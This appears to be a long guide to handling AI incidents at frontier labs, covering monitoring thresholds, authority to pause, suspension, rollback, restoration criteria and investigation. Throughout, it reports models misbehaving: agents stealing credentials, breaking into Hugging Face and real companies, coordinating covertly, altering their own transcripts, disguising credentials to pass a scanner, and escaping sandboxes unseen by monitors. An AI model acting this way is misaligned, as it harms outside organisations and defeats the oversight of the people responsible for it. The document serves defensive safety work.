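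The indicators are more useful than the levels, though only some describe things staff can observe directly. Unauthorised resource acquisition leaves traces such as a login or a network connection. Scheming and goal misgeneralisation are explanations for a model's behaviour, so they are better assessed during the investigation.

Apollo Research's scale grades outcomes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From these they derived three degrees of loss of control. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. A Deviation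 becomes Bounded loss of control when economic damage reaches the level at which the US government treats an event as national.

The Hugging Face break-in would presumably count as a Deviation, and so would almost any emergency in its first hour. An engineer who used this scale to decide how strongly to react would therefore react mildly until it was too late. Stix and colleagues wrote the scale for policymakers, not for deciding how to respond to an emergency, and they warn that its boundaries are not exact. But their idea of persistence suggests that the person on call could usefully ask whether the problem will be harder to stop in an hour than it is now. If an agent is collecting passwords, it will be, however little damage the agent has done.

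### OpenAI's protocol after the break-in

OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before July. Its August technical report added a protocol for misalignment under the heading "Changes made", though only some of the changes were in force by then and the rest were still planned.

OpenAI connected the monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions to a system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. They should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show, within 30 minutes of the page, that the alert is false. OpenAI also began to require this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers any use with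 tools.

The new decision rule requires staff to pause when they are unsure whether continuing is safe. In June, they could let the evaluation continue without showing that it was safe. The new rule suits real emergencies because staff can seldom be sure within half an hour, though that is often long enough for them to become worried.

The rule still leaves gaps. It applies only to the most severe alerts, so an alert's grade can decide the outcome before anyone has looked at it. OpenAI "expects" a pause, which is weaker than requiring one. "The relevant activity" could also mean one agent, one evaluation or every run of the model. In July, OpenAI took days to go from stopping ExploitGym to stopping the whole model family, so the protocol should say whether staff must first pause the agent, the evaluation or every run.

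In August, OpenAI had yet to complete most of its escalation protocol. It was developing a framework to define which behaviours require escalation and the response for each severity level. Its examples were attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls. It planned to name the teams that must join a response and decide who may pause or terminate activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. During training, separate thresholds would distinguish misalignment that needs immediate containment from misalignment that staff can correct during the run or before the next one. OpenAI was also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page.

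By November some of the automatic controls existed. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, described its safeguards for models in development. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported that training now takes place without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt the output of a model in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order. On July 19, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first shutdown. If the new controls work as described, almost all of any future delay will come from people deciding whether to order a shutdown.

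### Models that are harder to monitor

OpenAI's alerts depend heavily on what models write while they reason, and that evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2, 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

One measure was how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down can also plan a good deal without leaving a trace. Recent models were also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when researchers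 told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told.

In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, using a monitor that had access only to their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so good sandboxes and good monitors reinforce each other.

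OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It found that models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call their measures of these two abilities imperfect indicators of how easy a model is to monitor.

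Reasoning monitors are still worth having, and an alert from one is still a good reason to pause, but companies can rely less and less on the absence of an alert. A responder who has 30 minutes to show that an alert is false should not clear it just because the model's reasoning looks innocent. A company should base more of its most serious triggers on network records and decoy passwords, which do not depend on what the model writes.

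### How many false alarms to accept

Researchers reasonably object that if a model is easy to stop, people will stop it without good reason. Each pause wastes expensive computing time, and a team paged every night for false alarms will soon stop paying attention. The weight this objection deserves depends on numbers that a company can estimate.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and a monitor gives each one a suspicion score. The company has to choose the score at which the monitor pages someone. On average a serious incident happens once every 100 days, and costs $20 million if nobody catches it. Each false page costs $2,000 in staff time and paused work. The figures are invented, but the method works with real ones. The expected cost per day is

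N × f × c + r × (1 − d) × M

where N is the number of sessions, f the false alarm rate, c the cost of a false page, r the number of incidents per day, d the share of incidents that the monitor catches, and M the cost of missing one.

| Score needed for a page | False alarm rate | False pages per day | Incidents caught | Cost of false pages per day | Cost of missed incidents per day | Total per day |
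|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 95% | $200,000 | $10,000 | $210,000 |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 85% | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| High | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 60% | $2,000 | $80,000 | $82,000 |

The medium threshold costs the least, even though staff would answer nearly 1,200 false pages for every real one. Real incidents are so rare that almost every page is false even at a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

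The best threshold depends on the cost of a missed incident. The high threshold is best if that cost is below about $7 million, and the low threshold is best if it is above $180 million, despite a hundred false pages a day. Wasted time is therefore a weak objection to the low threshold for a company that thinks a missed incident could end in a catastrophe.

Cheaper pauses have a similar effect. If better tools cut the cost of a false page to $200, the low threshold costs $30,000 a day, slightly less than the medium threshold at $32,000. Spending money to make pauses quick and easy to undo therefore also helps a company catch more incidents.

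The right threshold also varies between kinds of work. In the review described above, Anthropic found trouble in 6 of its 141,006 evaluation runs, or about 1 in 23,500, which is more than 400 times the rate in the example. At that rate, a company with 1,000 such runs a day would have an incident every three or four weeks. Even if missing an incident cost only $1 million, the low threshold would be the cheapest, at about $4,100 a day, compared with $6,600 for the medium threshold and $17,000 for the high.

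A monitor could use a lower threshold for tasks that no model has solved, since these are even riskier. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the July incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The monitor could use a higher threshold for models running with the instructions and software that customers get, since OpenAI found that these can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack its surroundings during ExploitGym.

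Monitoring also adds computing overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. This overhead affects whether monitoring is worthwhile, but not where to set the threshold, because it is the same at every threshold.

If models become harder to monitor, companies will catch a smaller share of incidents. Undetected escapes in AISI's weakest sandbox rose by at least 30 percentage points. If the medium threshold in the example caught 55% of incidents instead of 85%, its total cost would more than double, to $110,000 a day. Lowering the threshold would help only if the monitor still gave the missed sessions slightly raised suspicion scores.

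These sums leave out the effect of constant alarms on the people who answer them. A hundred pages a day, at up to half an hour each, would take up to 50 hours to check. Tired staff would start to clear pages without reading them, and the low threshold would no longer achieve its 95% catch rate. The researchers' objection is right here, and the remedy is to page people less often than the system acts. Suppose that at the low threshold the system only freezes the suspicious session, at a cost of $20, and a slower, more careful monitor decides whether to page anyone. If that monitor discards nine in ten of the false alarms and one in fifty of the real ones, staff get ten false pages a day and the total cost falls to about $36,000. The careful monitor should draw on different evidence from the first, because two monitors with the same blind spots would do worse than this.

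### Who may stop a model

An incident commander directs the response, keeps track of what everyone knows and has the authority to order a stop. Putting one person in charge prevents contradictory orders and makes someone responsible for asking every team what it has seen. During OpenAI's response to the July 5 server failure, those questions might have revealed the May sighting of the message board.

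If only the commander can stop a model, one person's mistake can leave it running. Suppose an alert goes to three people, each of whom would recognise a real emergency 60% of the time. If any of them may stop the model, and they judge independently, the chance that someone does is 94%. If all three have to agree, it is 22%. Letting any of them stop the model also leads to more unnecessary stops. If each would wrongly stop 2% of harmless sessions, together they would stop about 6%. Colleagues in the same chat channel influence each other, so both effects would be smaller in practice, but letting any of them act is still worthwhile as long as a stop causes little disruption and is easy to undo.

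Who may stop a model should depend on how much disruption the stop would cause. Anyone who receives a page should be able to pause a session or an evaluation alone, without persuading the researchers who own it. Suspending a whole family of models or cutting off a research cluster is far more disruptive and can damage other work, so only the commander or a deputy should order it, and neither should need an executive's permission. One of them must be reachable at all times. The company should also promise not to penalise anyone who stops a model in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

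Automatic shutdown is faster than any of these people, and OpenAI's stated goal is to have it for all severe problems. It works best when the evidence is clear and the shutdown is limited in scope. If a sealed test has exchanged data with the internet, pausing it requires no human judgment. But automatically halting a major training run would be hard to justify if a monitor had only flagged the tone of an agent's reasoning. For cases in between, a company can page someone and stop the activity automatically if no one answers within a few minutes. This is a sensible default at times like Sundays, when the person paged may just be asleep.

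Agents may attack the automated shutdown controls, much as they took the monitoring tool's credentials in July. The controls should run on systems that no agent can reach, and staff should be able to cut the power or the network manually if the controls fail.

Restarting a model calls for more caution than stopping it, because a mistaken stop wastes some time, while a mistaken restart can put a dangerous model back into use, as happened when OpenAI resumed its evaluations on July 7. The team that wants the model back is held up by the delay and bears little of the risk, so it is badly placed to judge whether the model is ready. Someone else should approve the restart, after checking that the conditions written down when the model was stopped have been met.

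After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. In August it said that before resuming them it would tighten limits on internet access, monitor the tests in real time, and review how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made these changes by October 1 and could resume most of the work. AISI was still judging its own changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but anyone could compare what it had done with what it had promised.

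OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could take on this role. The group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, already assesses whether safeguards are adequate, but it only makes recommendations to the company's leadership. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would give an approver something definite to accept or reject.

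The approver also needs a deadline. Researchers will tolerate many false alarms if each one usually delays their work by an hour, but they will argue against every pause if the usual delay is a week.

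## Suspending, rolling back and restoring a model

An order to stop a model has to specify what to stop. Halting one agent's session takes seconds and disrupts almost no work, while shutting down a model and everything trained from it can leave a whole research department idle. Responders also need options between these two, because they will delay acting if their only option is a total shutdown.

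### The deployment corrections framework

The graduated approach comes from O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 framework for released models, which sorts "deployment corrections" into five groups. A company can restrict who uses the model, by blocking some users or serving only an approved list. It can limit how often people use the model. It can remove abilities, for example by filtering outputs or preventing the model from setting its own sub-goals. It can forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes applications or connections to outside tools. Finally, it can shut the model down, which might mean withdrawing it from sale, cutting the power, destroying the weights, or banning its return until an independent reviewer approves.

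Companies can combine these measures. In one of the framework's fictional cases, unknown people are misusing a model, so the company limits the number of requests for everyone except approved customers in fields such as energy and the emergency services. In another, attackers could break into the approved accounts too, so the company cuts off everyone. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a range of options partly because companies will be readier to act if they can choose a small restriction that breaks fewer customers' products. They also saw that people depend on a model more the longer it is available. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to rely on either.

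These measures work less well inside the company, where many of the model's users are programs, such as training runs that use it to grade answers or monitors that check other models. Blocking an employee's account may not stop jobs the employee has already started. Researchers may also load the weights directly, bypassing any limit on requests through the usual interface. In-house restrictions therefore have to apply to the resources every job needs, which are computing time, the stored weights and network connections.

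A company that suspends an in-house model has no customers to warn or service contracts to break, but its staff may depend on the model more than a customer would. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Several teams had seen attendance fall at their help sessions for researchers, and one had stopped holding them because people were asking agents instead. If OpenAI suspended those agents, its researchers would need the help sessions again.

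### Seven steps, from mildest to most severe

| Step | What it stops | What it costs | How responders confirm that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | An agent's use of particular systems, passwords or tools | Some tasks fail | Attempt the forbidden actions from inside the agent's environment |
| Limit users or tasks | Use by people or programs outside an approved list, or for risky work | Other teams wait or use an older model | Compare the approved list with a log of who is running the model |
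| Throttle | Activity too fast for people or monitors to follow | All work with the model slows down | Count actions per hour across all sessions |
| Pause sessions | Further actions by the agents in those sessions | Hours of unfinished work | Check that the agents, and any programs they started, are inactive |
| Stop evaluations or training | New agents of the same kind, and further learning of bad habits | Idle computers and delayed models | Try to launch a run, and check computing use model by model |
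| Quarantine the weights | Any use of the model without approval | Researchers lose the model, and investigators may too | Search all storage for copies and try to load one |
| Shut down derivative models | The same fault in models trained from the suspect one | Possibly other research models or a product | Check every running model against a record of its ancestry |

Responders can start at any step. If an agent is attacking another company, they should pause it at once and work out its permissions later. Throttling it would be a mistake, because the attack would continue at a slower pace. Throttling is more useful when agents seem to be behaving well but are producing changes faster than staff can check them.

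Narrowing an agent's permissions is easy, but it is hard to confirm that the new limits work. After OpenAI's repairs of July 5, the route that responders had closed stayed closed, but the agents found another. Responders should therefore test not only whether the old password still works, but also whether an agent can reach anything it is not supposed to reach.

Pausing a session can also leave programs that the agent started still running. Greenblatt describes agents in the July incident that set up automatic programs to send information back to the other agents after their own runs had ended. Responders who pause an agent need to look for anything it left running, including on machines outside the company. Where possible, they should freeze a session instead of ending it so that investigators can examine its state.

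OpenAI went further on July 20 and temporarily shut down the service that runs code for its models during training. It also paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. The pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release lasted two weeks.

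Stopping work on one model may have little effect on a company's total output. On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra to its more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking ability. According to OpenAI, in the following week the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. The computing power assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in this work, and that the total fell by about 2%.

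Researchers had apparently moved their work to other models, so the restriction disrupted OpenAI less than the drop in Astra work suggests. Total computing use would barely change when work moves this way, so responders need figures for each model to confirm a suspension. They should also check where the work has gone, as it may have moved to a model with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI quarantined the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity by isolating its checkpoints in restricted storage, removing the copies from their original locations and beginning to change the encryption keys. As a result, Greenblatt and two researchers from METR could not query the model and had to work from records of what it had done. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query it either. A plan could avoid this by allowing investigators to run one copy in an isolated environment, with approval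 for each experiment.

Models trained on a suspect model's outputs are harder to find than models built from its weights. Greenblatt's investigation, for example, did not cover whether OpenAI's research model might have generated training data for the company's products. A shutdown order should cover both kinds, but it will miss any model that is not on the company's list, as OpenAI found when one more checkpoint turned up on July 29.

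### Why an older model does not undo an incident

Engineers can often end a software incident by reinstalling the previous version, but returning to an older AI model does not undo what the suspect model has already done. Its work may include code, derivative models, training data, changes to settings and permissions, and experiments whose results shaped the next model.

The amount of such work can be very large. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's stock market filing. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports from the same filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

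The 90% figure covers one month's additions, and Anthropic uses several versions of Claude, so a single bad version would not put the whole codebase in doubt. But rolling back the code would erase nearly everything the company had built since it began using the bad version, including fixes for known security flaws.

A model can influence research without producing code that people can later review. Anthropic says that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). A model that leads a project can choose which experiments to run and which results to rely on. If it abandoned a promising safety method for a bad reason, searching the codebase would not reveal the mistake.

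The older model may also have the same fault. In a fictional case from O'Brien and colleagues, a model secretly takes computing power from other users. The company shuts it down, cancels plans to train it further, and does not replace it with any earlier model until staff have checked whether those models could do the same. The events of July support this caution. OpenAI found that some of its other models had also learned, in rare cases, to improvise ways of communicating during training, and its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack.

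Staff can't assume that rolling back to an earlier checkpoint of the same model is safer unless they test that checkpoint too. An early checkpoint of OpenAI's research model would presumably probe its surroundings less often than the final version, but that wouldn't make it trustworthy.

### What a company needs to have recorded

Responders can only trace a model's influence if the company recorded it at the time. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping track of where a model is hosted and who has access to it. For an in-house model the company also needs records of what the model made and what staff made from it:

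- For each model, the weights it started from, the data it learned from, any other models that wrote or graded that data, and the location of every checkpoint.
- For each change to the code, the model and version that wrote it, the session it came from, and the person or model that approved it.
- For each dataset, the models that generated, filtered or scored its contents.
- For each change to an account, permission or network setting, who or what made it, and the previous value.

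These records let staff list everything derived from a given model within minutes. Otherwise, they have to treat all work from the period as suspect, including work by people and by other models.

Like security logs, these records must be kept where the agents can't alter them. Greenblatt found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts from the July incident. The alterations were small experiments and easy to spot, but the same method could have hidden more serious activity. The company should also create the records as the work happens, without relying on the model's own account of what it did.

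### A worked case: six weeks with an untrustworthy model

Suppose a company with 400 engineers has used a new model for six weeks when someone discovers that it deliberately weakened a safety test and hid the change. Nobody knows whether this was the only time. The company suspends the model, quarantines its weights and goes back to an older one. It then has to decide what to do about the six weeks of work done with the suspended model. The figures in this case are invented, except for the 90% share of code and the cost of reading transcripts.

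If 400 engineers each add ten changes a day to the codebase, they produce 120,000 changes in 30 working days. The model wrote 90% of them, or 108,000. The company can spare 60 reviewers, each with six useful hours a day. At an hour per change, they would need 300 working days to review all the model's changes.

They therefore have to sort the changes by how much damage a hidden flaw could do. Security, monitoring and training code comes first, because a flaw there could let a model go unnoticed or pass its faults to a successor. The model wrote 2,160 changes of this kind, or 2% of its total. Another 18% are in shared research code that many teams still run. The remaining 80% are scripts for single experiments, charts and other work that affects little else.

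Careful review may not be enough for the most sensitive code. Suppose a reviewer catches a deliberately hidden flaw 70% of the time. Two reviewers working independently would catch 91% of such flaws. If the model had planted ten, there would be a 61% chance that they would miss at least one. Having two people each spend an hour and a half on every change would also take 6,480 hours of work.

Rebuilding is safer here and takes less work. The company restores this code to the version from before the model arrived, and engineers rewrite only the 500 changes they still need. Each change takes four hours to write and one hour to check, for a total of 2,500 hours. Engineers should start with the security repairs made during the six weeks, because restoring the old version brings back the flaws those repairs fixed.

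| What the model affected | Amount | Decision | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, monitoring and training code | 2,160 changes | Restore the old version and rewrite the 500 changes still needed | 2,500 |
| Shared research code | 19,440 changes | Screen everything with an older model; people read the 10% it flags and a random 2% | 2,300 |
| Scripts and other minor code | 86,400 changes | Delete what nobody uses and read a random 500 | 250 |
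| Accounts, permissions and network settings | 3,000 changes | Reset them all and approve again the 600 still needed | 150 |
| Experimental results | 2,000 results | Repeat the 40 on which current plans depend | 400 |
| Training examples | 5 million examples | Discard them all | Few |
| Models trained on those examples | A successor and a monitor | Return the successor to a checkpoint from before it saw the examples; retrain the monitor | Mostly computing time |

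The total is about 5,600 hours, or just over three weeks for the 60 reviewers. They should start with the monitor and the security code, because they can't trust the rest of the work without both. The older model that screens the shared code should preferably come from a different family, because a closely related model might miss the same problems.

Random sampling is only good enough for the minor code. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 500 changes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of the changes are bad. That could still mean up to 520 bad changes among the 86,400, which the company can accept if the worst outcome is a broken chart.

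Discarding all the training examples is wasteful because most are probably fine, but nobody can read 5 million of them. If they were too valuable to lose, the company could train two small models, one with the examples and one without, and compare how they behave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR recommends experiments of this kind for investigating misbehaving agents. If the company found no difference, that would be reassuring only about the behaviours it had tested.

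Investigators will also want to read the sessions in which the model did its work. Greenblatt's team used about $400,000 worth of AI services to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. If each of the 108,000 changes came from a separate session, analysing every session at that price would cost over $30 million. Ordinary sessions should cost much less, because the transcripts from the July incident were exceptionally long. It would still make sense to start with the sessions behind the 2,160 sensitive changes, which should cost no more than about $650,000.

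The weakest assumption in this case may be that the company knows which model wrote which code. If two models had each written half of it but the company had recorded only that it was "AI-generated", reviewers would have to sort through twice as much code as necessary.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of one model's suspension and return. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and a limited group of staff was using it under monitoring. OpenAI suspended it partly because it had posted on GitHub without authorisation. In another case, OpenAI reports, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem and tried to recover them from the evaluation system. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised its credentials to get through and told the user that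 it was doing so.

Approving or blocking one action at a time works poorly for such a model, because each action may look acceptable when the sequence does not. OpenAI therefore added the monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI says that improving results on the tests based on past failures also led to safer behaviour in use.

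Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed or what share of the bad actions was caught. It judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity, and gave three examples. In the first, the model started a second coding agent with its approval checks turned off, although the task didn't require this. In the second, it noticed that a resource had disappeared, began exploring other machines without good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In the third, it issued a command that would have ended every program it had permission to end on the machine it was using, but the command timed out.

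OpenAI's severity grading of the third example is questionable, since the command did no damage only because it failed to run. A company deciding whether a model can return should grade an action by what it would have done if it had worked. The second example also deserved more weight than its outcome suggests, because a more serious incident could begin with a model entering other people's machines without a reason.

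OpenAI acknowledges that its replays could not recreate the old situations perfectly, and that a model may not repeat the same bad action because its behaviour is partly random. A replay in which nothing goes wrong may therefore mean that the safeguards work, or only that the model happened not to misbehave that time. Replays also cover only failures that someone has already noticed.

After the replay, OpenAI restored limited access. On July 20, several weeks later, it reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards since access was restored. That day, it also discovered that other agents had broken into Hugging Face during evaluations that its monitors did not cover. Its repairs may have worked well for the use that prompted them but not protected against similar behaviour elsewhere in the company.

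The new monitor also lets the user resume a paused session if the alert seems to be false. This is convenient and probably fine for minor alerts, but someone else should decide about serious ones, because the user wants the task finished.

### When a model may return

O'Brien and colleagues ask for an "extremely high bar" before a company brings back a model that could cause a catastrophe, but do not specify what the bar should be. OpenAI's two suspensions suggest five conditions:

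1. Staff can explain why the model misbehaved, well enough to predict when it would do so again. OpenAI could not do this when it restarted its evaluations on July 7.
2. The model passes repeated replays of its old failures, as well as new tests that the people who repaired it have not seen.
3. Staff have found and dealt with what it left behind, including copies, passwords, running programs, code and training data.
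4. The new safeguards cover every place where the model will run, including training and evaluation.
5. The model returns to one kind of work at a time, and staff have agreed on what would make them suspend it again.

The number of replays the second condition requires depends on how often the model failed before the repair. If it misbehaved in one of every five attempts at a task, it would pass a single replay 80% of the time even without the repair, but it would pass 14 in a row less than 5% of the time. If it misbehaved in one of every hundred attempts, it would take about 300 clean replays to reach the same 5% threshold.

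OpenAI followed the fifth condition after the Hugging Face break-in. It approved workloads separately, with rules for each workload's environment, network access, instructions, monitoring and review. Even lower-risk cybersecurity tests did not resume automatically. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first. This was sensible for models that were not under suspicion, since the company needed that research to make its repairs. A model suspected of deception should do safety work last, because that work would give it the most opportunity to avoid being caught again.

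Some models should not be restored at all. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that behaves in catastrophically dangerous ways whenever it has access to outside resources. They also describe how drug companies paused trials of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments when a participant fell ill. An independent safety board could then recommend restarting the trial, keeping it stopped, or restarting slowly with more testing. Whoever approves restoring a model at an AI company should have the same three choices, because if they can only approve or delay, everyone will expect them to approve eventually.

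### The pressure to restore early

A company sees the expense and delay of a suspension from the first day, but may never see the harm it prevents. Experts told Fortune, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. For a company of OpenAI's size, the delay to its research probably matters more.

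Competitors add to the pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its stated reason concerned the effect of one developer pausing alone. This is a serious argument against a long halt to all frontier development, but a much weaker one for restoring a single suspect model, because the company can use other models in the meantime, as OpenAI did when its researchers moved their work away from Astra.

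According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the company's pause was a positive sign. She argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of setting a fixed delay. The article adds that nothing guarantees they will do so. Unless a government has ordered the shutdown, the company decides how much time is enough. Several people who might have argued for more time had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems.

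A company can reduce this pressure before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write exceptions into their service contracts, so that promises to customers do not push them to bring back a dangerous model. For in-house work, a company should likewise avoid promising a launch date that depends on one model being available every day. Teams should also practise working with the older model, so that a suspension slows them down without stopping them. If the approver's deadline passes without a decision, the model should stay suspended.

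Pressure to loosen safeguards continues after a model is restored. OpenAI made the first version of its long-running model's safeguards conservative, then adjusted them to interrupt people less often. Some adjustment is reasonable, because staff will look for ways around a monitor that constantly stops harmless work. But a series of small relaxations could bring back most of the original risk without anyone approving it. Each time a company loosens a safeguard, it should rerun the old replays to check that the safeguard still catches what it caught before.

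## Investigating a model found to be misaligned

Staff can't judge whether a suspended model should return to use until they know why it misbehaved. If its instructions were wrong, staff can correct them in an afternoon. If its training taught it to cheat, every model trained the same way may have learned to cheat too.

Further investigation may overturn the first explanation of a model's behaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access but a misconfigured test environment had given it to them. In September, after running experiments on the models, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and concluded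 that their behaviour was misaligned.

### Preserving the evidence

Containment often destroys evidence. When OpenAI replaced its compromised package server on July 6, it erased the messages that agents had left there. Staff had preserved the old server's storage, but Greenblatt and the two METR researchers who studied the incident with him saw only one transcript (the record of an agent's reasoning and actions) from before the replacement. OpenAI copied the agents' next message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran it. The team found only failed attempts to alter or delete messages but could not rule out that another attempt had succeeded.

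Responders should therefore copy the evidence to storage that no agent can reach before they rebuild anything. They need:

- The model's exact weights, with the instructions, tools and monitoring settings it had at the time.
- Complete transcripts, including the model's reasoning and the time of every action. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate times only for the start and end of each run, so Greenblatt's team had to estimate the rest from moments when an agent happened to check the date.
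- A separate record of the commands that actually ran, because agents in July had learned to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another.
- The model's training data and the scores it earned in training, which may show where it learned the behaviour.
- Every alert, and the staff messages and decisions that followed it.

Companies may have legal reasons to do this too. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Companies also need to keep ordinary transcripts for a long time. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January and nobody noticed it until August, so a company that deleted its transcripts after six months would probably have lost the evidence.

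### Establishing what the model did

Investigators should write down what the records show before they discuss the model's motives, and keep the two separate. Anthropic now says its July claims about what its models believed were too strong, because it based them on the models' own statements.

Investigators also need to know how much of the activity their records cover. Greenblatt's team checked this by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. OpenAI had at first supplied about 285 transcripts, mostly found by searching for signs of the break-in, and the check suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of it. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and the team traced 93 of 100 messages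 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

The team did not learn that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts until its last visit, when it had the larger set. An earlier search for deception had missed this. Outside investigators could use the same sampling method whenever a company chooses which records to show them.

### Searching past activity

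Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The 141,006 runs it reviewed were those in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found the three incidents, which involved six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
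- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, then used credentials leaked by one of the systems that installed it to enter a security company's database.
- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations by July 30, and neither had noticed the activity.

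The AI agents that Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, staff discovered the omission and a fourth incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying to abandon a task whose target had become inaccessible. This brought the total to seven runs.

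Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Comparing the results of two searches can suggest how many incidents both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by trapping twice. If one search finds *a* incidents, another finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Anthropic's first and last searches found three and four incidents, with three in common, so the estimated total is four. This is only mildly reassuring because the formula assumes the searches are independent, and both of Anthropic's looked for internet access and relied on AI. They could easily have missed a model that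 did something harmful without leaving the company's network. A company could measure its search better by planting invented incidents among the real transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

### Testing rival explanations

| Explanation | How to test it | What investigators would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty instructions | Correct the instructions and rerun the model from just before it misbehaved | It stops, and does not start again later |
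| A broken task | Offer a version of the task that the model can complete honestly | It completes the task and leaves other systems alone |
| Learned cheating | Compare checkpoints and search the training records for rewarded shortcuts | It cheats on unrelated tasks, and does so more after training that rewarded cheating |
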